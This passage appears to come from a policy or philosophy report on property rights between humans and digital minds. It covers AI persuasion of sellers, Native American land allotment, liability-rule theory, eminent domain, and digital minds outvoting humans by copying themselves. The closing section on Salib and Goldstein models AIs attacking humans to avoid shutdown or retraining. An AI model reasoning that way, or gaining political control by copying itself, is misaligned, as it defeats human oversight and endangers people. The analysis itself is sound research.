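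The fading is a good argument for letting sellers cancel. Suppose a conversation with a digital mind lowers the value Ruth places on her house from $180,000 to $140,000, and she sells it for $150,000. If her valuation then recovers as much as the participants' opinions did, it will rise to about $174,000, and she will cancel if she may. The digital mind could still keep the house by offering $175,000, but she would then lose $5,000 by her original valuation instead of $30,000.

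The study doesn't establish how long the period should be. The researchers measured opinions five to ten months after the conversations, so the effect might have lasted for most of that time or faded within a week. A ten-month period would make ordinary sales very inconvenient. The buyer would also have to leave Ruth alone during the period, because Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would prolong or strengthen the effect.

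A speed limit might be more useful than a long wait. The law could require digital buyers to send short messages at a human pace, a restriction that removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters in the experiment. Ruth would still face a buyer as persuasive as a very good debater. Requiring the buyer to say that it is an AI would probably help less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. An AI adviser working for Ruth could check the buyer's claims, but the experiments did not test this.

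A ban is more suitable than a cooling-off period when the seller cannot reverse the transfer. A surgeon cannot put a kidney back, and a voter who sells her vote cannot reclaim it after the election. A poor person who sells his electricity share for $20,000 may spend the money before the cooling-off period ends and be unable to return it. A neutral party could hold the payment until then, but that would not help someone who is selling because he needs cash today.

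The case for a ban is also stronger if the buyer can always reach the seller. If Ruth talked every day to an AI companion that wanted her house, no waiting period would give her time away from its influence. The law could bar her companion from buying from her but still let other digital minds make offers.

### When Native American land became saleable

The United States has tried both inalienable and saleable land on the same reservations. The General Allotment Act of 1887 let the government divide reservations into individual plots, with 160 acres for the head of a household. The government was to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could use it but not sell it, and then grant full title. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) describes the policy's supporters as a coalition of reformers, who wanted to protect the owners until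 they had experience of private property, and local politicians and speculators, who wanted to open the land to white settlers.

According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*, Native American landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. About 60 million of the acres lost were "surplus" land that tribes ceded or sold to the government, which passed it on to settlers and companies, so most of the loss doesn't show what happens when individuals may sell. Another 27 million acres were lost after later laws let heirs sell inherited plots and let officials end the trust early.

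Free choice by owners does not fully explain even those 27 million acres. McMillen (2025), in *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, reports that the government issued more than 32,000 full titles between 1906 and 1920, about 10,000 of them without the recipients' consent. A full title made land taxable as well as saleable. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman, said in 1928 that she had not wanted hers and had to sell because she could not pay the taxes and her debts. A ban on voluntary sales would not have saved her land if the county could still seize it for unpaid tax.

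The earliest titles are a better test, because at first owners generally had to apply for them. Officials approved nearly every application in 1907 and 1908, and in 1908 they found that 60% of the people with full titles had already lost their land. Some may have applied because they wanted to sell, and been glad of the money. But the commissioner of Indian affairs wrote in 1920 that owners often sold for too little and that many ended up homeless.

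Other evidence suggests that many families left the land. Dippel and Frye (2019), in *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households*, find that full title was associated with lower rates of farm living and home ownership. *Land Titles and Dispossession* (2019), which compares two Minnesota reservations, finds that many people moved from self-employed farming to wage work after allotment. Wage work might have been an improvement for some of them, but a wage would be a poor substitute for land if digital minds made human labour nearly worthless.

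The history also shows how easily officials can mistake compliance for consent. In 1923, a federal appeals court largely accepted the argument of three Coeur d'Alene owners that the government could not end their tax exemption without their consent. Officials then refused to help most other owners, reasoning that anyone who had accepted a title and mortgaged or sold the land had given up their rights. A law that let humans sell to digital minds would need to require stronger evidence of consent than a signature.

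### Land that still cannot be sold

In 1934 Congress ended allotment and kept the remaining trust plots in trust, so many now lie next to plots with full title. Dippel and colleagues compared the two kinds using satellite images from 1974 to 2012. To avoid comparing good land with bad, they compared each plot only with others in the same two-by-two-mile square. They also used the original owners' birth years, because younger people received their plots later and had less time to get full title before 1934.

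In the 2020 version of the study, the share of land under cultivation was 4 percentage points lower on trust plots than on plots with full title, and the share with buildings or other development was 0.2 points lower. That version also roughly estimates that full title would add $973 to $4,765 to the value of an acre, or $156,000 to $762,000 for a 160-acre plot. The later version, Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2024), reports that plots with full title were 13% more likely to be developed and had 35% more land in cultivation.

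The study supports three explanations for this. A bank is reluctant to lend against land it can't sell if the borrower fails to pay. Farmers can't easily combine neighbouring plots into larger farms. And the number of owners keeps growing, because when an owner dies without a will, the heirs share the plot equally and can't sell it or buy one another out.

A trust plot now has 13 claimants on average. One 40-acre tract on the Lake Traverse reservation had 439 owners in 1987. A third of them received less than five cents a year in rent, and the largest share brought in $82.85. The ban on sales had kept the land in the families of its original owners, but the land was worth almost nothing to most of them.

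Some of this harm took a long time to appear. In 1974, trust plots were no less developed than plots with full title, so the whole gap in 2012 arose after that. A ban on sale that seems harmless at first may therefore do more harm as new uses for the land emerge. This could happen much faster in an economy that digital minds were transforming.

### Protection without lock-in

These results don't show that the original owners would have been better off with full title. A satellite image of a ploughed field doesn't show whether the family that received the land in 1900 still owns it. Suppose a plot would be worth $500,000 today with full title and $350,000 in trust. If 60% of families with full title lost their plots, the land kept by the other 40% would be worth only $200,000 when averaged over all the families. For full title to match the trust on average, the families that lost their plots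 would need to have received the equivalent of $250,000 each, half the land's full value. Owners who lost their land in tax sales or to fraud may have received far less.

The harm from lock-in also depends on details that lawmakers could change. Dippel and colleagues found more land use on plots that tribes owned collectively than on individual trust plots, but they don't claim that the type of ownership caused the difference. If it did, one reason might be that a tribe can decide what to do with its land without tracking down 439 heirs.

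According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Property rights land use and economic development* (2023), Frye suggests lenders that work with Native American communities, or a gradual change like Mexico's 1992 land reform, rather than privatising all the remaining trust plots. Mexican farmers could at first sell or lease land only within their own community. If they used the land productively, they could later obtain full title and sell to outsiders.

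A rule that let humans sell only to other humans would resemble the first stage of the Mexican reform. Banks could still lend against a house, farmers could combine their fields, and one heir could buy out the rest. The rule would avoid much of the harm that Dippel and colleagues found on trust land, but owners would give up any higher price that digital minds would have paid.

It is less clear when a second stage should begin. American reformers expected that after 25 years owners would have enough experience to deal with white buyers. Human owners might never catch up with digital buyers, and the results of the debaters' eight hours of coaching are not encouraging. The restriction might therefore have to last until owners have trustworthy AI advisers.

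Short leases would let humans earn money from digital minds without selling to them. At a 5% interest rate, the digital mind's $2 million valuation of the two acres corresponds to $100,000 a year, and the family's $600,000 valuation to $30,000 a year. A ten-year lease at $65,000 a year would split the gain equally and return the land to the family at the end. The law would have to limit the length of such leases, because a 999-year lease has practically the same effect as a sale. Leasing would work better for a field than for a home, since the family would not get its house back if the digital mind had demolished it to make room for servers.

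## Whether a right that can be taken for payment is still a right

Under a liability rule, the family can still sell its two acres, which a ban on sales would prevent, but it cannot refuse to give them up for the set price. If any digital mind may take the land by paying $400,000, the family may seem to have no right to the land, only a right to $400,000 when one takes it.

The puzzle remains even if the official price is accurate. Suppose the court sets the price at $600,000, which is what the place is worth to the family, and the digital mind pays it. The family is no worse off by its own valuation, but it still has to leave because someone else decided it should.

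### Control or value

In *Rethinking the Theory of Legal Rights*, Coleman and Kraus (1986) are surprised that nobody had found the Arizona feedlot decision paradoxical. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a liability rule protected the feedlot's entitlement, yet the developer could close the feedlot against its owner's will by paying a price set by a court.

On what Coleman and Kraus call the classical liberal view, a right marks out an area that its holder controls. The family's right to its land is its power to decide who uses the land, and no level of well-being can replace that power. A liability rule preserves the value of what the family owns, and having to pay deters some takers. But it gives control to whoever pays, so on this view the idea of a right secured by a liability rule makes no sense.

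On the economic view, a right guarantees its holder a certain level of welfare. If the digital mind's payment keeps the family at that level, the family has received everything it was entitled to.

Coleman and Kraus reject both views as accounts of what a right is. They describe the making of a legal right in four steps:

1. A community decides what its legal institutions are for, such as promoting welfare or protecting liberty.
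2. It picks out certain interests or liberties for special treatment and calls them rights. At this stage a right is only a marker, like an asterisk beside the interest.
3. It applies a property rule, a liability rule, an inalienability rule or some combination to each right. The rule determines what the holder can claim from other people.
4. It creates institutions to enforce those claims, such as injunctions, damages or criminal penalties.

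Lawyers usually treat the three rules as ways of protecting a right that already exists. Coleman and Kraus ask what that right included before anybody applied a rule to it. Suppose a liability rule protects Jones's right to his watch. If the right already let Jones refuse to part with the watch, the liability rule contradicts it. If it did not, some other rule must have settled what the right included.

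The family therefore has a right under either rule, but the two rights differ. Under a property rule, it has a claim that nobody take the land without its agreement. Under a liability rule, it has a claim to payment. Coleman and Kraus define a liability rule so that, where it alone applies, the family may not even negotiate a sale, and a digital mind that is ready to pay has a claim that the family not interfere. They treat the more familiar arrangement, in which a claimant may either bargain or take and pay, as a mixture of the two rules.

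This account stops either side from winning the argument by definition. It may still seem only to relabel the problem, because a family told that it has a "right" to its land learns very little until it also learns which rule applies. Schwartz and Markovits thought that the content of an entitlement often settles the remedy. Coleman and Kraus reply, in effect, that the content itself needs a justification, which the meaning of the word "right" cannot supply. Someone who thinks families should control their homes has to say why that control is worth protecting.

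### Paying for permission and paying for a wrong

Coleman and Kraus also distinguish two purposes of payment. It can make a taking legitimate, so that a digital mind that pays the family has fully respected the family's right. Or it can redress a wrong. In that case, only the family's agreement would have made the transfer legitimate, and the digital mind has still wronged the family even after paying.

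Coleman and Kraus test the distinction on a hiker who gets caught in a blizzard, shelters in a stranger's cabin, burns the furniture to keep warm and eats the food. The philosophers Joel Feinberg and Judith Jarvis Thomson agree that the hiker acted permissibly but owes the owner compensation. One explanation is that the hiker infringed the owner's right, though with good reason. Another, which Coleman and Kraus point out, is that the owner's right against a freezing stranger may only ever have been a right to payment, in which case a hiker who pays has respected it completely. Neither explanation would excuse a vandal who wrecked the cabin for fun and then paid for the damage.

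In *Spano v. Perini* (1969), a company that had blasted without negligence had to pay for the damage to a garage. Its payment can plausibly count as the price of permission to blast. But Coleman and Kraus argue that it would be ludicrous to say the same of a drunk driver's payment to a pedestrian he has run over.

The drunk driver is a problem for the economic view. Reckless driving does more expected harm than good, so an economist wants to say that the driver should not have done it. But if the pedestrian's right guaranteed only a level of welfare, a driver who fully compensates the pedestrian has respected it. To say that he violated a right, the economist has to accept that some rights include more than welfare. Coleman and Kraus conclude that even a legal system designed purely to promote welfare will sometimes do best by giving people control.

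They also reject an argument they find implicit in Richard Posner's work, that a victim who accepts compensation consents to what happened. On this view, a victim could withhold consent only by refusing the money. A family that objected all the way to court, lost its land and accepted the $400,000 would count as having agreed.

In the conflicts this report covers, whether a payment buys permission or redresses a wrong affects what else a court can do. If $400,000 buys permission, the family's case is over once the money arrives, but if it redresses a wrong, a court may also order the digital mind to return the land, punish it, and stop it from doing the same to the neighbours. Payment for unavoidable noise or an accidental blackout buys permission, while payment for a house that a digital mind deliberately seized redresses a wrong.

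Paying for an act does not always make it permissible, even if the victim has a right only to payment. Coleman and Kraus give the example of torture. If the law gave victims only a claim for damages, a torturer who paid would fully satisfy that claim, but the torture would still be wrong on other grounds. Likewise, if a digital mind fitted a man with an implant against his will, paying the official price would not make the act permissible.

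### Using people without their consent

The philosopher Robert Nozick gives one answer to why control is worth protecting. He regarded respect for individual rights as the key standard for judging state action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974), he treats rights as "side constraints", which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, however good.

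A side constraint differs from a goal of having as few violations as possible. Suppose a group of digital minds is about to seize five houses, and officials could prevent this by seizing Ruth's house and giving it to the group. Officials who wanted to minimise seizures would take Ruth's house, but a side constraint against seizure would forbid it, because the constraint applies to what the officials themselves do. Nozick calls the goal of minimising violations a "utilitarianism of rights".

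His reason is that people lead separate lives. A person who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to avoid more pain later, and she is the one who benefits. Imposing a loss on one member of society for a larger gain to others cannot be justified in the same way, because society is not a further being that enjoys the gain. If officials take Ruth's house for a super-beneficiary, its gain does not make up for her loss, however large the gain is.

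This is a powerful objection to taking the house for nothing, but it is less decisive when the taker pays, because Ruth then gets something back. Nozick's discussion of tools suggests how he might reply. If somebody lends you a tool on condition that you use it in a certain way only if the gain exceeds a certain amount, you cannot do whatever you like with it, but it is still a tool. A law that let anyone remove a person's kidney for $200,000 would impose a similar condition. It would stop people who expected to gain less than $200,000, but everybody else could still use the person as a tool.

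Nozick's argument, however, applies most directly to the body, because he says that political philosophy is concerned with only certain ways of using people, mainly physical aggression. Extending it to the family's land also requires a reason to think the land is rightfully theirs.

He also hopes largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate a constraint to prevent a moral catastrophe. Digital minds could make that question hard to avoid. If the two acres were the only site that could keep ten million of them running, many believers in side constraints would probably allow the taking. They could still say that the digital minds had infringed the family's right, as some say of the hiker, and owed the family more than the price of similar plots.

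Side constraints would also protect digital minds if they are persons with lives of their own. Humans could not sacrifice one to benefit thousands of humans. But Nozick observes that people don't usually apply such strict constraints to their treatment of animals, though he thinks animals count for something. A digital mind that could suffer but could not plan a life might similarly have a claim to consideration but not to a veto.

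### Why not allow every crossing that somebody pays for?

In a later chapter, Nozick asks why a society should ever prohibit an act instead of letting people do it and pay compensation. Two of the topics he discusses there, fear and how the benefits of exchange are divided, are relevant to the family's case.

A payment of $600,000 would leave the family as well off as if nobody had wanted the land. But this "full" compensation gives the family none of the surplus it could have bargained for.

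Paying people who lose their homes does not compensate everyone else for the fear of losing theirs. Suppose that digital minds take ten of a town's 1,000 houses each year, always at a price that leaves the owner no worse off. Every household worries that it will be next and would pay $500 a year to be free of the worry. Together the households would pay $500,000 a year, but each year 990 of them receive no compensation. The harm would be far worse if digital minds could take kidneys on the same terms.

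Nozick also asks the opposite question: why a society should not prohibit every act that might harm someone without their consent. One answer is that such a society would have to forbid driving.

### A public choice about how readily things change hands

In *A Broader View of the Cathedral* (Calabresi, 2014), Calabresi argues that a society can use liability rules to make entitlements of a certain kind change hands more or less readily than they would in a market, by changing the official price. Some scholars treat damages for injury as a private matter, in which a victim gets redress from whoever did the harm. Many economists treat them as a second-best imitation of the market, for use when bargaining costs too much. Calabresi accepts that liability rules can do both of these jobs, but objects that the two accounts leave out society's use of the price.

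Calabresi's examples show how far the official price can differ from the market price. In Italy, the state used to pay owners what their land was worth in its existing use. According to family legend, his great-uncle kept valuable land outside Bologna as farmland, and when the state took it for an airport, he received only its low value as a farm. Such a rule might encourage owners to sell or develop their land. The opposite idea, paying owners more than the market price, came up in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), in which the US Supreme Court let a city take private homes for a redevelopment scheme whose immediate beneficiaries were private developers. Justice Kennedy asked whether owners in such cases should receive a premium, and Calabresi gives four times the market price as an example.

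Suppose bidding by digital minds raises the market price of the two acres from $400,000 to $1 million, although the land is still worth only $400,000 as a place to live. Under the old Italian rule, a digital mind could take it for $400,000. If the digital mind had to pay the market price, the family would get $1 million. If it had to pay four times the market price, or $4 million, a digital mind that values the land at $2 million would not take it, so the family would in practice have a veto against that buyer.

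Calabresi accepts that people build expectations around whatever rule they live under, and that ignoring these expectations does harm. He cites the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who claimed that anybody may break a contract and pay damages. Other lawyers considered this heresy because it ignored the expectation that people keep their promises. A legislature that replaced the family's veto with an official price would disappoint a similar expectation. But Calabresi also allows that a society might find that protecting such expectations means giving up too much.

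He stresses that he is describing these choices, not endorsing each of them. His account shows that a liability rule can express a public purpose, so it isn't necessarily a failed attempt at a property rule. But the account doesn't resolve the objection of an owner who agrees with Nozick that the public has no right to set a price on her home or body.

### How the humans came to own it

The case for a veto looks different to a digital mind that owns nothing, because a veto protects whatever its holder has, including things the holder should never have got. Taxes and debts forced Tsomah, the Kiowa woman, to sell her land, and a property rule now protects whoever owns it, even against her descendants.

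Digital minds could have grievances of the same kind. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. They also think society may owe compensation to some early AI systems, either for restrictions that public safety required or for the great benefits those systems brought. Suppose a developer makes a digital mind work for years without consent or pay, and uses the $1 million it earns to buy land. The digital mind then has a claim to the land because its work paid for it, whether or not it needs or would enjoy the land more than the developer does.

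Nozick's followers would find this claim especially hard to dismiss, because his theory of property judges a holding by its history. But under the same theory, the developer's debt gives the digital mind no claim on the family's two acres, which the family bought with its own wages. If the victims could not trace their earnings to particular owners, a tax on everybody who had profited from unpaid digital labour would be fairer than seizing whichever houses digital minds wanted.

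A subtler unfairness can arise even if nobody steals anything. Suppose the law bars digital minds from owning land until 2060, humans own all of it by then, and the law then gives every owner the same veto. Digital minds would have the same right as humans to keep any land they owned, but they would never have had a chance to acquire any.

### Substrate and origin

In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) formulated two principles against discrimination. Both concern moral status, which a being has if it matters for its own sake.

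- Substrate non-discrimination: if two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of, they have the same moral status.
- Ontogeny non-discrimination: if two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

*Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (Bostrom, 2001) had earlier compared a bias in favour of carbon-based minds to racism. The principle about origins is already familiar for humans, since few people think a child conceived in a laboratory matters less than any other child.

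Suppose engineers make a digital copy of Ruth's brain that thinks and feels just as she does, and the copy buys Quinn's house. Losing a house it loves would hurt the copy exactly as much as it would hurt Ruth. But the law gives Ruth a veto and lets anybody take the copy's house at the official price. If the reason is that the copy runs on silicon, or that engineers made it, the law conflicts with the two principles.

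The principles still allow some differences in treatment. They don't apply to a trading program without experiences, because it differs from Ruth in more than its material. They also give little guidance on minds that work very differently from hers. Shulman and Bostrom expect that some digital minds will differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. Bostrom and Shulman add that beings with equal status may still deserve unequal treatment. Parents may favour their own children, for example, and a doctor may have reason to give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient who will benefit from it for longer.

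Someone defending a human-only veto might appeal to special ties and say that a community may put its own members first. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could become members too. A person may have closer ties to a digital adviser or colleague than to a human stranger on the other side of the world.

The ease of copying is a better reason for treating digital minds differently, but it justifies rules about how many owners there are, not the loss of an owner's veto. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing whether a special rule is fair by asking whether we would accept it for humans in the same circumstances. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, societies would probably limit how many they made. If people could duplicate themselves, a person might have to share one vote with all their duplicates. Similarly, a law could make copies share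 the property of the mind they came from. But it is hard to imagine a law that let strangers take a woman's house because she had a duplicate.

### The same veto for every owner

A law could avoid the discrimination by giving every owner, human or digital, the same veto. This would cost human owners less than they might fear:

| | Veto for humans only | Same veto for every owner |
|---|---|---|
| A digital mind wants the family's land | It needs the family's consent | It needs the family's consent |
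| The family wants a digital mind's land | It may take the land at the official price | It needs the digital mind's consent |

The family's own land is equally secure whether only humans have a veto or digital minds have one too. If digital minds have one, the family loses only the power to take their land. Suppose a digital mind owns the neighbouring two acres, which are worth $2 million to it and $600,000 to the family, and the official price is $400,000. Under a veto for humans only, the family could take the land and gain $200,000, while the digital mind would lose $1.6 million. The law would discriminate against digital minds and, in this case, cause a net loss of $1.4 million.

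An equal veto would still favour those who arrived first. A digital mind created in 2070 might own nothing, but so might a human born that year to parents without property. The principle about origins implies that their complaints are equally strong if they are otherwise alike. Taxes and grants that helped both kinds of newcomer would address these complaints better than a power to take particular people's homes. The cost would depend on the number of newcomers, which is one reason to regulate copying. In a 2001 paper, Bostrom proposed a stricter limit, under which beings would not be created at all if they were likely to harm the interests of existing persons.

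Shulman and Bostrom give a qualified defence of letting humans keep their property even when digital minds could get more welfare from it. They call this a wise practical compromise under moral uncertainty, and compare it to protecting the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison supports leaving humans enough to live well. It gives less support to a human veto over the taking of anything they own, because rhinos can be protected without being given most of the land.

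### Resources nobody owns yet

A veto protects owners, so it cannot determine who should own unowned resources, which include the largest ones. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the overwhelming majority of resources in the Solar System lie beyond Earth, and conclude that existing property arrangements don't offer a stable framework for the future.

Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If humans had a perfect veto over everything on Earth and digital minds got the rest, the human share of sunlight would be far below the 0.01% in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. A 0.01% share would be about 200,000 times as much sunlight as reaches Earth.

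A liability rule works no better here, because it requires the taker to pay the holder, and an unclaimed asteroid has no holder. Lawmakers have to return to the question that Calabresi and Melamed put first, which is who starts with the entitlement. Doing nothing would again favour the stronger party.

One option is to let whoever reaches a resource first keep it. Digital minds, which need no air or food, would probably reach most asteroids before humans did. An equal veto would then protect their claims against humans as firmly as it protects the family's land against digital minds. The philosopher John Locke held that people who take things from nature should leave enough and as good for others, a condition that Nozick discusses in his account of acquisition. Taking the first few asteroids might easily meet this condition, but meeting it would become much harder if a population of digital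 minds could keep copying itself until it had a use for every asteroid.

Another option is to auction the asteroids and share the proceeds. If they sold for $16 trillion, eight billion humans would get $2,000 each. If 72 billion digital minds also received equal shares, everyone would get $200. Anyone who could copy digital minds before the count would have an incentive to do so, unless copies had to split a single share. Lawmakers could instead reserve a fixed share for humanity, such as the 10% Bostrom and Shulman suggest, and divide the rest. Unlike a tax on existing property, either method could give digital minds a great deal without taking anything from a present owner.

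This makes unowned resources the easiest means of meeting the moral claims of digital minds, but it would be dangerous for humans to take no share of them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to resources in space could quickly dwarf one without it and leave the smaller society powerless in a conflict. Humans who kept all the land on Earth but had no share of these other resources might keep their veto only as long as those who held them chose to respect it.

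## Who sets the price and who enforces the rule

A right to refuse a sale is worth little if nobody will stop a buyer who ignores the refusal. The family on the two acres relies on police and courts to keep a digital mind off the land under a property rule, and to make it pay for the land under a liability rule. Even a ban on sales needs officials to undo the sales people make anyway.

A liability rule also makes the family depend on whoever sets the official price. A digital mind that values the land at $2 million will take it whether the price is $600,000 or $40,000, so the assessor decides only how much wealth the family keeps. If digital minds planned a thousand such takings, persuading the assessor to cut each price by $100,000 would save them $100 million.

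### Taking a house for somebody who cannot buy it

If a digital mind values a home more than its owner does but has no money, a government could use eminent domain to take the home on the mind's behalf and have taxpayers pay the official price. The US Constitution requires that the taking be for public use and that the owner receive just compensation.

*Takings* (Miceli and Segerson, 1998) describes two ways of reading "public use". The first allows the government to take property only to provide public goods such as flood defences, which protect people whether or not they pay. Miceli and Segerson find this unconvincing because the state may have to force people to contribute to a flood barrier, but it can usually buy the concrete from willing sellers. The second allows the state to take property when holdouts would block a project that needs many parcels. Private developers face holdouts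 too, but they can use anonymous buyers, whereas a government has to announce its plans in order to fund them.

Neither reading clearly covers one super-beneficiary that wants one house, because its happiness is not a public good and the house belongs to one family rather than a thousand owners.

American courts have read the phrase "public use" more broadly. Susette Kelo and several neighbours refused to sell their homes to the city of New London, Connecticut, which wanted the land for a redevelopment it expected to create over 1,000 jobs and raise tax revenue. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the city take the homes. Justice Stevens, for the majority, held that a public purpose was enough and deferred to the city's view that economic development was one. Justice O'Connor objected that the government could then take any home and transfer it to an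 owner who would use it more profitably, and she expected people with political influence to benefit most.

*Kelo* would most obviously help a rich digital mind that promised jobs and tax revenue, which a poor one could not do. But if digital minds legally counted as members of the public, a city might argue that housing ten thousand of them was itself a public purpose, much like building homes for poor families.

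After the decision, the redevelopment stalled, and the site of the houses was still empty a decade later. More than forty states responded to the decision by restricting takings for private development. Their response shows that voters can restore a veto that a court has weakened, but it depended on voters who sympathised with homeowners.

### How much the government should pay

Courts usually award market value, which undercompensates owners who are especially attached to their homes. There are precedents for paying more. Under the Mill Acts, someone who built a dam to power a mill could flood land upstream, but had to pay its owners 150% of market value. For a plot with a market value of $400,000, that formula would give the family exactly its reservation price of $600,000.

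The amount of compensation affects how both sides behave. If the government pays nothing, it may treat land as free and take too much, a problem that economists call fiscal illusion. If it pays for everything an owner has built, the owner may build too much. Suppose Ruth could spend $100,000 on an extension worth $110,000 to her, but there is a one-in-five chance that the government will take the house and demolish it. That risk lowers the extension's average value to $88,000, yet Ruth gains $10,000 by building it if the government will pay her its full value. As a remedy, Miceli and Segerson discuss paying owners for a sensible amount of building, whatever they actually built. But the body that sets the price would then have to decide what is sensible, which gives it even more discretion.

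The legal scholar Frank Michelman proposed that the government decide whether to pay owners at all by comparing the cost of settling with them against the "demoralization costs" of leaving them unpaid. These include the distress of the losers and their sympathisers, and the production lost when people who fear the same treatment work and invest less. If settling would cost $200,000 and leaving the owners unpaid would cost $500,000, the government should pay.

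Michelman's test could be dangerous for humans who no longer do useful work. Their demoralization would reduce production very little, and if few others sympathised, the cost of not compensating them might fall to $50,000. The test would then favour taking their land without compensation, unless other owners began to fear losing theirs.

### When digital minds are the majority

Shulman and Bostrom point out that if every mind had an equal vote, a large digital majority would control both transfer payments and the system of property rights. That majority could take human holdings without breaking any law. For example, it could replace the owners' veto with an official price, appoint the assessors and then lower the price.

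A digital mind might not need to buy votes, because it could copy itself. If a copy costs $100 a year to run, the mind could outvote a town of 1,000 people by running 1,001 copies on election day, which would cost about $274.

An equal basic income could harm humans even if every digital voter wished them well. Suppose a state with a million human residents divides $24 billion a year equally among all its residents. Each human needs $12,000 a year to live. A digital mind needs only $100, in line with Shulman and Bostrom's illustration in which the energy for one human could support 120 digital minds.

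| Digital minds | Yearly payment to each resident | How long it supports a human | How long it supports a digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24,000 | 2 years | – |
| 1 million | $12,000 | 1 year | 120 years |
| 3 million | $6,000 | 6 months | 60 years |
| 23 million | $1,000 | 1 month | 10 years |
| 239 million | $100 | 3 days | 1 year |

Once there are more digital minds than humans, the payment no longer keeps a human alive. A digital population that started at one million and doubled every month would pass 239 million within eight months.

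The number of digital minds would keep growing even if humans went hungry. A new mind costs $100 to run, so when the payment is $6,000, it receives $5,900 more than it needs. Anyone who can create minds and collect their payments profits from making more until the payment falls to $100.

Taxing digital minds would increase the budget, but each would have to pay a great deal for the payments to cover a human's needs. If every digital mind paid $1,000 a year, the payment to each recipient would fall towards $1,000 instead of towards zero, but a human needs $12,000. Dividing the money by need would not help humans either. A state that wanted to buy as many years of life as possible would spend $12,000 on 120 digital minds before spending it on one human.

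### Limits on copying, shared votes and entrenched rights

Shulman and Bostrom suggest several remedies that protect different things. One is to make anyone who creates a digital mind post a bond large enough to meet its needs. At a 5% return, a $2,000 bond would provide $100 a year indefinitely. But an equal basic income also goes to residents who can support themselves, so keeping everyone's payment at $24,000 a year would take a $480,000 bond for each newcomer. The newcomer would still have a vote, whatever the size of the bond.

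A quota on new digital minds limits the number of payments and votes, but if it allows any growth, it only delays the point at which digital minds equal humans in number. If the state permitted 20,000 a year and the human population stayed at a million, that would take 50 years.

Sharing votes among copies deals well with copying just before an election, since 1,001 copies of one voter would have a single vote between them. It deals less well with a company that designs 1,001 slightly different minds, because the law would have to say how different two minds must be before each gets a vote. It also becomes less fair as copies lead separate lives. A copy that has had its own friends, work and opinions for forty years could reasonably object that its origin as a copy shouldn't limit it to a thousandth of a vote.

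A constitution could make human property rights hard to change. If a change needed 75% of all votes, three million digital minds could pass it over the opposition of a million humans. Requiring separate majorities of humans and of digital minds would stop digital minds from winning the vote by copying themselves. But a constitution still depends on judges and police to enforce it, and digital minds might come to fill those posts.

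Shulman and Bostrom's idea of creating mostly digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement would help here, especially if those minds designed their successors to want the same. They respond to the worry about engineering consent by saying that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, and that a modest respect for humans' interests need not interfere with the rest of its life. Creating such minds would protect humans better than a written rule alone, but only if programmers know how to make these motives last through many generations.

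### Why humans and AIs might attack each other

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what law could do if AI systems have goals that humans do not share. They consider systems that plan strategically and could defeat humans but are not certain to. The systems need not be conscious.

Under current law, a digital mind belongs to the company that made it. If it spends computing power on its own goals, the company has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the company. The digital mind therefore has a reason to disable humans first.

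Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, AIs and humans. Each can attack the other or leave it alone, and higher numbers are better for the player who gets them.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. AIs therefore do better by attacking in either case, and the same is true of humans. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening AIs with punishment changes little, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

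Salib and Goldstein examine a law that bans needlessly deleting AIs or changing their goals but still lets owners make AIs work for them. In their example, this law keeps the peace only while owners exploit AIs. AIs that obey exploitative owners get 1,500 and the humans get 3,500, so obeying is better for AIs than attacking, which would bring them 1,000. If humans left AIs alone instead, AIs would get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful.

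The result also depends on the exact figures. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. They would then get less than 2,999 from exploiting AIs, so they would rather leave AIs alone and get 3,000, and AIs would attack. AIs would also have little reason to trust such a law, because humans would lose as much as AIs gained from it and could repeal it.

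### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it, but courts can enforce small bargains, such as giving an AI computing time in return for help with a vaccine. An AI that couldn't own property could lose its earnings to anyone who seized them, and if it couldn't sue, it would have to bargain with people who could threaten to destroy it.

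In the model, each bargain gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 bargains, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by a surprise attack. Unlike a ban on deletion, trade benefits both sides with each bargain and gives both a reason to keep the system that makes trade possible.

The model doesn't account for people usually valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just require more bargains, but that is too optimistic. If each bargain is worth 0.1% less than the one before it, an endless series of them is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from an attack. With these payoffs, the decline must be less than 0.06% per bargain for the series to be worth more than the attack. That limit equals a discount rate of about 20% a year if the parties trade daily, but only 0.7% a year if they trade monthly.

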